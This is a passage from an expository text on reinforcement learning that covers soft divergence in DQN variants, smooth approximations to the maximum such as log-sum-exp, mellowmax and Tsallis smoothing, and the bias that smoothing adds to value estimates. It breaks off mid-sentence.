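In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often variants of DQN produced impossibly large value estimates. They trained the variants on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, varying the target, the number of observed rewards in it, the size of the network and the replay sampling. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They used the term "soft divergence" for estimates that exceeded this bound.

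| Target | Network that chooses the next action | Network that values it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Current | 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Target | About 10% |

Double Q-learning and the DQN target, which uses the target network both to choose the next action and to value it, were the two most stable. Inverse double Q-learning differs from Q-learning only in choosing the action with the target network, and this roughly halved the rate of soft divergence. Valuing the action with the target network lowered the rate further. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation and bootstrapping from the network being updated both contribute to soft divergence.

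Accumulated overestimation can push values above 100 even when learning is stable. By the earlier accumulation formula, an average excess of about 1 in every maximum would add 99 to all values at γ = 0.99. However, the estimates often rose above a million, which would require an average excess of more than 10,000 in every maximum if accumulation were the only cause. Estimates that large suggest that growth in the values was causing further growth. The estimates usually fell back below 100 later, and no run diverged without limit.

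The other settings mostly had the effects that theory predicts. With one observed reward in the target, 94% of Q-learning runs diverged softly, compared with 21% with ten. Strongly favouring transitions with large errors during replay, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like a table, but the Q-learning rate rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones, even though the larger networks played better. Across all settings, soft divergence tended to go with low scores, although some Q-learning runs with values around 1,000 played reasonably well.

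These figures are now dated because the runs lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, and the networks had only two convolutional layers.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, mostly for soft actor-critic on simulated robots. They deliberately promoted divergence by using very wide critics, no normalisation and several training updates per step of experience. They stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average value exceeded 10⁶ in size. At four updates per step, this happened within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walker and 11 of 32 on a four-legged one, but in none of 40 runs on three other robots. The runs on each robot differed only in their random seeds.

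The values learned by standard-size networks stayed bounded on the two-legged walker even at 16 updates per step, though Bu and colleagues tracked them for only 40,000 steps. So severe divergence seems to depend heavily on the configuration.

Soft actor-critic can diverge even though it takes the smaller of two critics' values and keeps its policy random. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the critic, none of 32 runs on the two-legged walker diverged, compared with 17 of 32 runs without it from the same seeds. Even so, the median return at the end was lower with normalisation than without it.

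## Replacing the maximum with a smooth function

The greedy policy and the slope of the maximum both jump when two actions tie for the highest value. A smooth approximation to the maximum avoids both jumps. Several such approximations are in use, and most come from a single construction.

### The maximum as a best average

Let p be a set of action probabilities. The average value Σₐ p(a) q(a) never exceeds the largest value, and it equals the largest value if p puts all the probability on the best action. Hence

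maxₐ q(a) = max over p of Σₐ p(a) q(a)

The average is linear in p, so nothing favours intermediate probabilities. Near a tie, a tiny change in the values moves all the probability from one action to the other. Subtracting a penalty h(p) that is lower for more even probabilities prevents this:

F(q) = max over p of [ Σₐ p(a) q(a) − λ h(p) ]

The temperature λ sets the amount of smoothing, and λ = 0 gives the original maximum. The penalty must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function in every direction. Each q then has exactly one best p.

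This best p is also the gradient of F. If q(a) rises by a small δ, the bracket rises by p(a)δ with p held fixed, and re-optimizing p adds only a term of order δ².

The slope is continuous because p cannot change quickly. Let p be best for q and p′ best for q′, and let ‖p − p′‖ be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Scale h so that it curves at least as fast as half the square of this distance. Then p beats p′ by at least (λ/2)‖p − p′‖² under q, and p′ beats p by at least as much under q′. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

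λ ‖p − p′‖² ≤ Σₐ (p(a) − p′(a)) (q(a) − q′(a)) ≤ ‖p − p′‖ · ‖q − q′‖

where ‖q − q′‖ is the largest difference between the values, as in the contraction proof. So ‖p − p′‖ is at most ‖q − q′‖/λ. For a worn engine, errors of 0.12 in opposite directions switch the greedy policy completely from replacing to keeping. With λ = 0.5, the same errors can move at most 12 percentage points of probability from one action to the other.

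This kind of smoothing also preserves the contraction. For any fixed p, replacing q with q′ changes the bracketed expression by at most ‖q − q′‖, so its maximum over p also changes by at most that much. F is therefore a non-expansion, and the Bellman operator with F in place of the maximum still contracts with factor γ. In *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, Nanda and Chen (2026) state this for a wide class of penalties and add that the smoothed operator is monotone, so raising a Q-value never lowers a target.

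The construction comes from *Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions* (Nesterov, 2005). The paper deals with minimising convex functions that contain an explicit maximum, and it reduces the number of steps needed for accuracy ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method is a separate idea that adds momentum to the minimisation steps, whereas smoothing changes the function being minimised.

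Smoothing and accelerated methods work well together, and Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) describe the combination in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*. If λ is proportional to ε, the slope of the smoothed function changes at a rate of order 1/ε, and an accelerated method then needs about √((1/ε)/ε) = 1/ε steps. These rates hold for convex problems, so they do not carry over to training a neural network.

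*SBEED* (Dai, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) applied Nesterov's smoothing to the Bellman equation. In this case, p is the policy in a given state, and the penalty adds to or subtracts from the reward depending on how random the policy is.

### Entropy gives log-sum-exp

The usual penalty is negative entropy, h(p) = Σₐ p(a) ln p(a). Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 if one action is certain to ln n if all n actions are equally likely. Subtracting λh therefore adds a bonus of up to λ ln n for randomness.

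The best probabilities have a simple formula. Let Z = Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ) and π(a) = exp(q(a)/λ)/Z. Then q(a) = λ ln π(a) + λ ln Z for every action, and substituting this into the bracket gives

Σₐ p(a) q(a) − λ Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) = λ ln Z − λ Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a)/π(a) )

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and π, which is never negative and is zero only if p = π. The best p is therefore π, and the smoothed maximum is

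λ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ)

This function is log-sum-exp. Its slope π is the softmax policy from the previous section, also known as the Boltzmann policy.

The sum contains the largest exponential and n − 1 others that are positive but no larger. It thus lies between the largest exponential and n times the largest, and taking logarithms gives

maxₐ q(a) ≤ λ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ) ≤ maxₐ q(a) + λ ln n

The gap equals λ ln n when all actions have the same value, and it is close to zero when one action's value exceeds all the others by many times λ. The next table shows both regimes for three actions with values 1.0, 0.9 and 0.

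| λ | Log-sum-exp | Probability of the action worth 1.0 | Worth 0.9 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0000005 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.031 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1.821 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |

Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the differences between the values. At λ = 0.1, the values of the two good actions differ by exactly the temperature, so the two actions share the probability. The bad action's value is lower by ten times the temperature, so it has almost no effect. A temperature that works for one problem may therefore be useless for another with larger or smaller rewards.

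### How sharply it bends

The derivative of π(a) with respect to q(a) is π(a)(1 − π(a))/λ, and with respect to another action's value q(b) it is −π(a)π(b)/λ. If the values move in a direction v, the second derivative of log-sum-exp is therefore the variance of v under π, divided by λ. It is largest near ties and almost zero where one action dominates. The second derivative with respect to a single action's value is at most 1/(4λ). Lowering λ brings the function closer to the maximum but concentrates the same change of slope in a narrower region.

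In the engine example, the Boltzmann policy at λ = 0.5 replaces a worn engine 61% of the time. Errors of 0.12 in opposite directions reduce this to 50%, almost the full 12-point drop that the bound allows. At λ = 0.1, the same errors reduce it from 91% to 48%.

*Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) uses the bounded curvature of log-sum-exp in an algorithm that estimates the value of a single state by querying a simulator. The algorithm first estimates the action values with an error of about √ε, then replaces log-sum-exp with its tangent at that estimate. The tangent's error is at most the squared error of the action values, divided by λ, so it is of order ε. The slopes of the tangent are probabilities, so the algorithm can improve the estimate by sampling one action from them instead of trying every action again.

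The number of queries grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, regardless of the number of states. For the ordinary maximum, Grill and colleagues cite a method whose number of queries grows as (1/ε) to the power log(1/ε), which is faster than any polynomial. A tangent does not help with the ordinary maximum, because near a tie its error can be as large as the error in the estimate. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of smoothing, since the faster algorithm computes the smoothed value, not the original one.

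### Random shocks lead to the same formula

Log-sum-exp also arises from an ordinary maximum over randomly disturbed values. Add to each q(a) an independent shock g from the Gumbel distribution with scale λ, for which

P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/λ))

The largest disturbed value is below x only if all of them are. Multiplying the n probabilities adds up their inner exponentials:

P( maxₐ (q(a) + g(a)) ≤ x ) = exp( −exp(−x/λ) Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ) )

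This is again a Gumbel distribution with scale λ, shifted by log-sum-exp. A Gumbel shock has a mean of 0.577λ, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. Subtracting this mean from each shock makes the expected maximum equal to log-sum-exp.

Action a has the largest disturbed value with probability π(a). This follows from the slope of the expected maximum, because a small rise in q(a) raises the maximum only when a attains it. In the example with λ = 0.1, the action with value 0.9 has the largest disturbed value 27% of the time.

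This result underlies economists' dynamic discrete-choice models, in which payoffs include random shocks. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, for example, the manager sees the shocks and always takes the best option. To an observer who cannot see the shocks, the manager's choices follow Boltzmann probabilities. Kang proves that, with centred shocks of the same scale, this model and the entropy bonus produce the same Q-values and policy. An observer therefore cannot tell from records of states and choices whether a manager reacts to hidden shocks or randomises on purpose.

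The Gumbel formula also gives the exact overestimation bias when the errors in the Q-values follow a Gumbel distribution. If n equally good actions have independent Gumbel errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the bias is 0.78σ ln n, which is 0.54σ for two actions and 1.80σ for ten. Gaussian errors give 0.56σ and 1.54σ. Log-sum-exp of perfectly accurate Q-values therefore equals the average maximum of the same Q-values with Gumbel errors added. Because the accurate Q-values contain no noise, the excess over their maximum is a smoothing bias, and more data will not remove it.

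### Mellowmax

Adding ln n to the entropy penalty makes it zero for equal probabilities and positive otherwise. The smoothed maximum then falls by λ ln n, which gives

λ ln( (1/n) Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ) )

*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) introduced this function to reinforcement learning as mellowmax. It approaches the maximum as λ goes to 0 and the mean as λ grows. It differs from log-sum-exp only by a constant for a given number of actions, so it has the same slope and curvature and is also a non-expansion.

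Asadi and Littman wanted a policy whose average Q-value equals mellowmax, so that SARSA could use mellowmax in its updates. The Boltzmann policy at the same temperature has a higher average, so they solve an equation numerically in each state to find a higher temperature that gives the required average. For the three actions above, mellowmax with λ = 0.1 is 0.921, and a Boltzmann policy has this average at a temperature of about 0.37. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, considered this search too computationally demanding for experiments with deep networks. Q-learning does not need the search, because it can use mellowmax in the target and choose actions by another rule.

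With many actions, mellowmax can fall far below the maximum. Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020) call this oversmoothing in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*. Suppose one action is worth 1 and 99 others are worth 0. With λ = 0.1, the Boltzmann policy takes the good action 99.6% of the time and log-sum-exp is 1.0004, but mellowmax is only 0.54. If every state has the same number of actions, the difference from log-sum-exp is the same in every target and does not affect the ranking of actions. If the number of actions varies, mellowmax penalises states with many bad actions.

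Gan and colleagues replace the equal weights 1/n in mellowmax with Boltzmann weights proportional to exp(αq), which brings the result closer to the maximum. But the new function is not always a non-expansion. For example, the value pairs (50, 1) and (5, 1) differ by at most 45 in each entry, while the function's results for them differ by 45.018 when α = 1 and λ = 1.

They prove that the Bellman operator still contracts if α is extremely small. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the proof requires a positive α to be below about 10⁻⁸⁷. An α that small makes the weights so nearly equal that the function is practically identical to mellowmax, so the guarantee barely applies to the settings in which the new weights would matter.

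### Tsallis entropy and sparse policies

The Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, however bad the action is. A quadratic penalty, h(p) = ½(Σₐ p(a)² − 1), does not. Its negative is a form of Tsallis entropy, and the best probabilities are

p(a) = max(0, q(a)/λ − τ)

with τ chosen so that they sum to 1. This rule is called sparsemax, since it gives a probability of exactly zero to actions that are too far behind. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses it in the Bellman equation and shows that λ controls how many actions remain in the optimal policy.

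With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the better one has probability (1 + Δ/λ)/2 as long as Δ is below λ. When Δ is at least λ, the policy is greedy and the smoothed value equals the maximum exactly. In the three-action example, the policy is greedy at λ = 0.01 and at λ = 0.1, the largest λ for which it is greedy. At λ = 1 the probabilities are 55%, 45% and 0, and the smoothed value is 1.20. The smoothed value's slope is continuous everywhere, but its curvature jumps whenever an action enters or leaves the policy.

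The Tsallis gap is at most λ(1 − 1/n)/2, so it stays below λ/2 for any number of actions. This bound is much smaller than λ ln n, but the same λ smooths the two functions by different amounts. If each action value changes by at most d, the Boltzmann probabilities change by at most d/λ in total, while the Tsallis probabilities can change by up to nd/λ when n is even. Matching the smoothness of log-sum-exp therefore requires a Tsallis temperature n times as high, which raises the bound on the gap to λ(n − 1)/2.

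On this fair comparison, Tsallis smoothing has a smaller gap than log-sum-exp for two actions (0.50λ against 0.69λ) and for three (0.89λ against 1.10λ). Samakhoana and Grimmer prove that no other smooth convex function that stays above the maximum has a smaller gap in these two cases. For four or more actions, log-sum-exp has the smaller gap.

They also show that for large n, every such function must exceed the maximum somewhere by at least about 0.81λ ln n. Logarithmic growth is therefore unavoidable, and a better function could reduce the worst-case gap by at most about a fifth. The result depends on measuring a change in the values by its largest component, which is appropriate here because the contraction theory does the same. With Euclidean distance, the best possible gap stays bounded as n grows.

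### The Boltzmann-weighted average

It may seem more natural to average the Q-values under the Boltzmann policy:

B(q) = Σₐ π(a) q(a)

Log-sum-exp equals this average plus λ times the entropy of π. The average uses the probabilities that solve the smoothed problem but omits the entropy term that made them optimal, so the earlier proof of non-expansion does not apply.

Its derivative shows what goes wrong. A rise in q(a) increases the average directly, by π(a), and also shifts probability towards a. Using the derivatives of π given above,

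∂B/∂q(a) = π(a) + Σ_b q(b) ∂π(b)/∂q(a) = π(a) [ 1 + (q(a) − B)/λ ]

These derivatives always sum to 1. For a non-expansion, their absolute values must also sum to at most 1, which rules out negative derivatives. But the derivative is negative for any action whose value is more than λ below the average. Slightly increasing such an action's value lowers the result, because the action takes probability away from better ones.

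With two actions, the effect is greatest when their values differ by about 2.4λ. A worn engine at λ = 0.1 is very close to this case. The derivatives of the average with respect to the better and worse values are then 1.10 and −0.10, so raising the better value by a small amount d and lowering the worse one by d raises the average by 1.2d. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator can therefore expand some distances by a factor of about 1.08. More actions make the problem worse. With one good action and 99 equally bad ones, the average can expand distances by a factor of 2.7 before discounting.

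Littman had shown by 1996 that the weighted average is not a non-expansion. This only removes the proof that there is a single fixed point, but a small example shows that there can really be several. Suppose that an agent can stop, which ends the episode with no reward, or continue, which earns 0.2 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.98, continuing forever is worth 0.2/0.02 = 10. Let x be the estimated value of continuing. With the weighted average and λ = 1, a fixed point must satisfy

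x = 0.2 + 0.98 · x / (1 + exp(−x))

and this equation has three solutions:

| Value of continuing | Probability of continuing | Nearby estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 63% | Move towards it |
| 2.99 | 95% | Move away from it |
| 9.98 | 99.995% | Move towards it |

The lowest solution sustains itself because expecting to stop soon makes continuing look barely worthwhile, which in turn makes the agent expect to stop soon. Value iteration from a table of zeros converges to this solution. Log-sum-exp has only one fixed point, 10.002. Mellowmax also has only one, 0.44, which shows that a unique fixed point can be inaccurate.

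Asadi and Littman published what they believed to be the first example of this kind. It has one state with two actions and a terminal state, with γ = 0.98. For a range of temperatures, including λ = 0.06, the weighted average has two fixed points. They ran SARSA with a Boltzmann policy at that temperature and a step size of 0.1. With this policy, SARSA's expected target contains the weighted average. The estimates never settled, because noise kept moving them from one fixed point to the other. The Q-values were stored in a table, so function approximation cannot have caused the failure.

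Such failures are not typical. Asadi and Littman also applied value iteration to 200 randomly generated problems. With the weighted average, value iteration failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on 8 problems, and 3 problems had more than one fixed point. Neither happened with mellowmax, which also needed fewer iterations on average (201 versus 232).

Song and colleagues point out that values that fail to converge can still stay bounded. When Q-values are stored in a table, an average of them always lies between the smallest and the largest, so bounded rewards keep the estimates bounded.

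They also emphasise that the weighted average approaches the maximum faster than mellowmax as λ falls. If the gap Δ between two actions is fixed, the average is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/λ)) below the maximum, which shrinks exponentially, while mellowmax's error shrinks only in proportion to λ. However, the exponential rate requires Δ to be large relative to λ. If Δ is about 1.3λ, the average is 0.28λ below the maximum at any temperature λ.

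### Three functions called softmax

The next table compares the smooth functions for the same three values, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, which have a maximum of 1 and a mean of 0.633.

| Function | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Position | Non-expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 1.000 | 1.031 | 1.821 | Above the maximum | Yes |
| Tsallis smoothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.203 | At or above the maximum | Yes |
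| Boltzmann-weighted average | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.798 | At or below the maximum | No |
| Mellowmax | 0.989 | 0.921 | 0.722 | At or below the maximum | Yes |

For any values, log-sum-exp is at least as large as the weighted average, which is at least as large as mellowmax. The weighted average is log-sum-exp minus λ times the entropy of π, and mellowmax is log-sum-exp minus λ ln n. The order follows because the entropy is at least 0 and at most ln n.

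Papers often call each of these three functions "softmax". Asadi and Littman use the word for the whole family, including mellowmax. Song and colleagues' "softmax Bellman operator" contains the weighted average, while Samakhoana and Grimmer note that log-sum-exp is "also known as the 'softmax'". In most of machine learning, the softmax function is instead the set of probabilities π. The name "mellowmax" also varies in meaning, as Dai and colleagues apply it to an operator built on log-sum-exp without the −λ ln n term.

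The confusion matters because the functions err in opposite directions, so a claim that "softmax" raises or lowers value estimates can be true of one and false of another. The temperature can also cause confusion, because Asadi and Littman, Song and colleagues, and Gan and colleagues all use its inverse. In their notation, a larger parameter means less smoothing, and the λ = 0.06 of the SARSA experiment appears as 16.55.

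## How smoothing moves the solution

Replacing the maximum with a smooth function changes the values an agent computes, even when the agent knows every reward and transition probability. In that case, the maximum causes no overestimation because the values contain no noise. The bias from smoothing accumulates over future steps much as overestimation does.

### How far the values move

With log-sum-exp in place of the maximum, the Bellman equation for state values becomes

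V(s) = λ ln Σₐ exp( [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] / λ )

The smoothed operator is still a contraction with factor γ, so the equation has exactly one solution, V_λ. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the contraction property for a general class of penalties.

To locate V_λ, apply the smoothed operator to the optimal values V∗. Log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by between 0 and λ ln n, so the result lies between V∗ and V∗ + λ ln n. The operator never lowers its output when its input rises, and adding a constant to every value raises the output by γ times that constant. A second application therefore gives at most V∗ + λ ln n + γλ ln n, a third adds at most γ²λ ln n, and in the limit

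V∗ ≤ V_λ ≤ V∗ + λ ln n / (1 − γ)

With 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the values can be up to 13.9 too high. Q-values shift by at most γ times this bound, the same amount the earlier accumulation formula gives when every maximum is too high by c = λ ln n.

The shift equals the bound if all n actions are equally good in every state, but it can also be tiny. Suppose that one of four actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and all lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1 as before, the value is only 0.0014 too high, because log-sum-exp almost equals the maximum when the best action's value exceeds the others by ten times the temperature.

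*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) bounds the smoothed values for any strongly convex penalty. If the penalty, including the factor λ, always lies between L and U, the smoothed values lie between V∗ − U/(1 − γ) and V∗ − L/(1 − γ). For log-sum-exp, L is −λ ln n and U is 0. For mellowmax, L is 0 and U is λ ln n, so it can underestimate V∗ by as much as log-sum-exp can overestimate it. For Tsallis smoothing with the same four actions and λ, the bound is only 3.75, but it rises to 15 at the temperature that matches the smoothness of log-sum-exp.

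The Boltzmann policy for V_λ also earns less real reward than the best policy. V_λ includes an entropy bonus of at most λ ln n per step, so removing the bonuses lowers the value by at most λ ln n/(1 − γ). Since V_λ is at least V∗, the policy's true value is below V∗ by at most this amount, which is again 13.9 in the example. For a general penalty, Geist and colleagues prove that the loss is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ).

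The same bound applies to an agent that computes the smoothed values but then acts greedily. Taking the greedy action once and then collecting V_λ is worth at least V_λ − λ ln n, and repeating the argument at every step gives the same total.

The engine example, with γ = 0.9 and two actions, shows how these quantities differ. All values in the table are for a good engine:

| λ | Smoothed value | True value of the Boltzmann policy | True value of the greedy policy | Boltzmann probability of replacing a worn engine |
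|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 | 5.34 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.38 | 5.27 | 5.34 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 4.31 | 5.34 | 53% |
| 1 | 9.43 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 49% |

At λ = 0.5, the smoothed value is 1.33 above the optimum, while the corresponding policy is worth 1.03 less than the optimum. The bound on both differences is 3.47. A smoothed value is therefore a poor forecast of the reward the agent will collect. The greedy policy is still optimal at this temperature, since replacing a worn engine has the larger smoothed Q-value. At λ = 1, replacing it no longer has the larger value, so the greedy policy never replaces the engine.

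### The exact solution of another problem

V_λ is the exact optimal value of a problem with a different reward. Log-sum-exp already contains an entropy bonus, so using it at every step means that the agent maximises the average of

Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state. Each step pays the usual reward and, on top of it, λ times the entropy. Geist and colleagues prove that exactly one policy is optimal for this problem, namely the Boltzmann policy for the smoothed Q-values, and that its value is V_λ. For any fixed policy, the regularised value is simply the ordinary value with the entropy bonus added to the reward.

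The smoothed Q-value of an action leaves out the bonus for the current state. That bonus does not depend on the action the agent has already chosen, as Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out for a closely related penalty in *Soft Q(λ)*. The Q-value does include the bonuses for all later states, and these can change which action looks best.

Take a starting state with two choices, neither of which pays anything immediately. One leads to a state with a single action, which pays 1 per step forever. The other leads to a state with four equivalent actions, each of which pays 0.9 per step forever. The single-action state is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the four-action state only 0.9/(1 − γ). But an agent in the four-action state can choose uniformly at random and collect an entropy bonus of λ ln 4 per step, so that state's smoothed value is

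(0.9 + λ ln 4) / (1 − γ)

The smoothed values favour the four-action state once λ exceeds 0.1/ln 4, or about 0.072. With γ = 0.99:

| λ | Smoothed value, one action | Smoothed value, four actions | Probability of choosing the four-action state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 96.9 | Almost 0 |
| 0.07 | 100 | 99.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.075 | 100 | 100.4 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 103.9 | Almost 100% |

The discount factor cancels out of the threshold because both the reward and the bonus arrive at every step, but it does affect how abruptly the policy changes. At γ = 0.99, a difference of a few thousandths per step adds up to several times the temperature, so the policy switches almost completely between λ = 0.07 and λ = 0.075. The policy can therefore change sharply with the temperature, even though smoothing makes it change gradually with the Q-values.

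The wrong choice reduces the discounted reward by 9.9. At λ = 0.075, the general bound on this loss is 10.4, so the bound can be nearly exact.

The same thing happens with the worn engine. The two actions have similar values in the worn state, so the Boltzmann policy is more random there than in the good state. At λ = 0.5, the entropy bonus is 0.35 per period in the worn state and 0.16 in the good state. Keeping a worn engine leads back to the state with the larger bonus, and above λ = 0.745 keeping has the higher smoothed Q-value.

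Overestimation from noise would push the agent in the same direction, but the reversal in the table occurs even with perfect estimates.

Mellowmax does not reverse this choice, because it subtracts λ ln 4 in the four-action state. But it can make the opposite mistake. If the better state has one action with reward 1 and three with reward 0, and the alternative has a single action with reward 0.9, mellowmax selects the alternative once λ exceeds about 0.072.

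Whether the shift is an error depends on the aim. Some researchers want the entropy bonus because random policies explore more and may be more robust. If the aim is to maximise the original reward, the bonus distorts the solution.

### Lowering the temperature

A low temperature λ keeps the distortion small. To keep the values within ε of V∗ in every problem, λ must be at most ε(1 − γ)/ln n. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and 4 actions, that is 0.00072. At that temperature, the policy splits the probability between two actions whose values differ by only 0.003 about 98% to 2%, so little smoothing remains.

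This worst-case figure is too strict for problems with clear gaps between action values. In practice, people choose the temperature by trial. Dai and colleagues varied it on a simulated swimming robot and got the best results at an intermediate value. They expect a higher temperature to make the solution easier for a function approximator to represent, but also to increase the smoothing bias.

Another approach is to start with a high temperature and lower it over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) does this with the Boltzmann-weighted average, whose Bellman operator can have several fixed points at a constant temperature. The paper proves that value iteration still converges to V∗ if the temperature λₜ in round t goes to zero.

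The proof compares each round with the ordinary maximum. The weighted average is at most λₜ ln n below the maximum, and the ordinary Bellman operator shrinks the previous error by γ, so

errorₜ ≤ γ · errorₜ₋₁ + λₜ ln n

Unrolling this over t rounds gives

errorₜ ≤ γᵗ · error₀ + ln n · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ λₖ

where k runs from 1 to t. The factor γᵗ⁻ᵏ makes old temperatures count for less and less, so the sum vanishes whenever λₜ does, however slowly. The weighted average itself never has to be a non-expansion. The argument also covers log-sum-exp and mellowmax, which are likewise within λₜ ln n of the maximum.

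A slow schedule costs time. With λₜ = 1/t, γ = 0.99 and 4 actions, the sum still allows an error of 0.16 after 1,000 rounds. Pan and colleagues consider schedules of the form λₜ = 1/tᵖ. The number of rounds needed for accuracy ε is then of the order of the larger of two quantities: the usual number for value iteration, and

(1 / ((1 − γ)ε))^(1/p)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this expression is 1,000 for p = 1 but only 32 for p = 2. Value iteration needs hundreds of rounds at this discount factor anyway, so a schedule of 1/t² adds little.

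They confirmed this on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, a single reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. Every fixed temperature left some error, which was smaller at lower temperatures. Lowering the temperature as 1/t² or 1/t³ gave the smallest error, and 1/t² converged about as fast as the ordinary maximum. With a known model, the falling temperature reduced the weighted average's error but did not improve on the maximum, so any advantage has to come from learning with noisy or approximate values. A deep version scored higher than DQN in 40 of 49 Atari games.

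By the same inequality, the long-run error of the weighted average at a fixed temperature is at most λ ln n/(1 − γ), even if the values never settle. The error can still be large. In the earlier example where an agent could stop or continue, the lowest of the three fixed points was 9.5 below the true value of 10, and the bound is 34.7.

Barber (2023), in *Smoothed Q-learning*, extends the idea to learning from samples. The target averages the next state's Q-values with weights that increasingly concentrate on the largest:

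r + γ Σₐ′ wₜ(a′) Q(s′, a′)

Let δₜ be the total weight on the other actions. According to Barber's proof sketch, the estimates converge to Q∗ under the usual conditions for Q-learning if δₜ also goes to zero. Replacing the maximum with the average changes the expected target by at most γδₜ times a bounded quantity, so the change vanishes as δₜ does. The agent can collect its data with any policy that keeps trying every action.

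Barber suggests two sets of weights. "Clipped max" gives the largest estimate a weight of 1 − δₜ and divides the rest equally among the other actions. The other set is Boltzmann weights with a falling temperature. These technically violate the condition when two actions tie, because they split the weight equally between them at every temperature. This does no harm, since the average of two tied values equals their maximum.

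The test used Sutton and Barto's example, with eight noisy actions in state B and 10,000 runs per method. The Boltzmann temperature fell as 10/t and the clipped weight as exp(−0.02t). Both versions moved left, the wrong choice, less often than Q-learning. Double Q-learning also reduced the problem, but its values converged more slowly. The test covers one small example with schedules Barber picked by hand, so it gives little guidance on how to choose a schedule elsewhere.

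Lowering the temperature during learning also reduces smoothness. If the values are still noisy when the temperature is low, near ties can again cause abrupt changes in the policy.

### Penalising changes to the policy

A fixed entropy bonus does not, by itself, make value iteration more tolerant of errors. Geist and colleagues bounded the loss in the regularised problem caused by errors in every round, and obtained the same bound as without regularisation. They concluded that the result justifies using regularisation but does not explain why it works well in practice.

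They also studied a penalty that leaves the original optimum in place. Instead of rewarding entropy, it charges the agent for moving away from its previous policy. Let π_k be the policy in round k and q_k the current Q-values. In each state, the next policy maximises

Σₐ p(a) q_k(a) − λ KL(p ‖ π_k)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution has almost the same form as the Boltzmann policy:

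π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_k(a) exp(q_k(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to sum to 1. Starting from a uniform policy and substituting each round into the next gives

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ exp( [ q₀(a) + q₁(a) + … + q_k(a) ] / λ )

The new policy thus depends on the sum of all past Q-values. Equivalently, it is the Boltzmann policy for their average at temperature λ/(k + 1), so the effective temperature falls as k grows, even though λ stays fixed.

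Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, identify this implicit averaging in approximate value iteration and use it to explain why the KL penalty helps. If the two Q-values for a worn engine have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every round, a greedy agent picks the wrong action 37% of the time when it uses a single round, but only 5% of the time when it uses the average of 25 rounds. This assumes that the errors are independent between rounds and that the underlying values stay the same. An error that recurs in every round, for example because the network cannot represent the true values, does not average out.

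The original optimum remains a solution because the penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. If the Q-values and the previous policy are both optimal, repeating that policy incurs no penalty, and no other policy can do better. In the example comparing a state with one action to a state with four, the agent gets no bonus for choosing at random among the four equivalent actions. The single-action state therefore keeps its advantage of 0.1 per step at any λ.

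Averaging also has a drawback, because early mistakes keep their full weight in the sum. Suppose one action appears better than another by 1 in each of the first ten rounds but is actually worse by 0.1. Even if all later estimates are exact, its lead in the sum takes another 100 rounds to disappear.

Nanda and Chen avoid this by giving recent Q-values more weight. Their "doubly smoothed policy iteration" keeps a running average

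Q̄_{k+1} = (1 − β) Q̄_k + β Q_k

where Q_k contains the exact Q-values of the current policy. The next policy maximises the average Q̄_{k+1} plus an entropy bonus that shrinks by a factor of 1 − β each round. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy is at least as good as the last one in every state, and after k rounds the loss is at most

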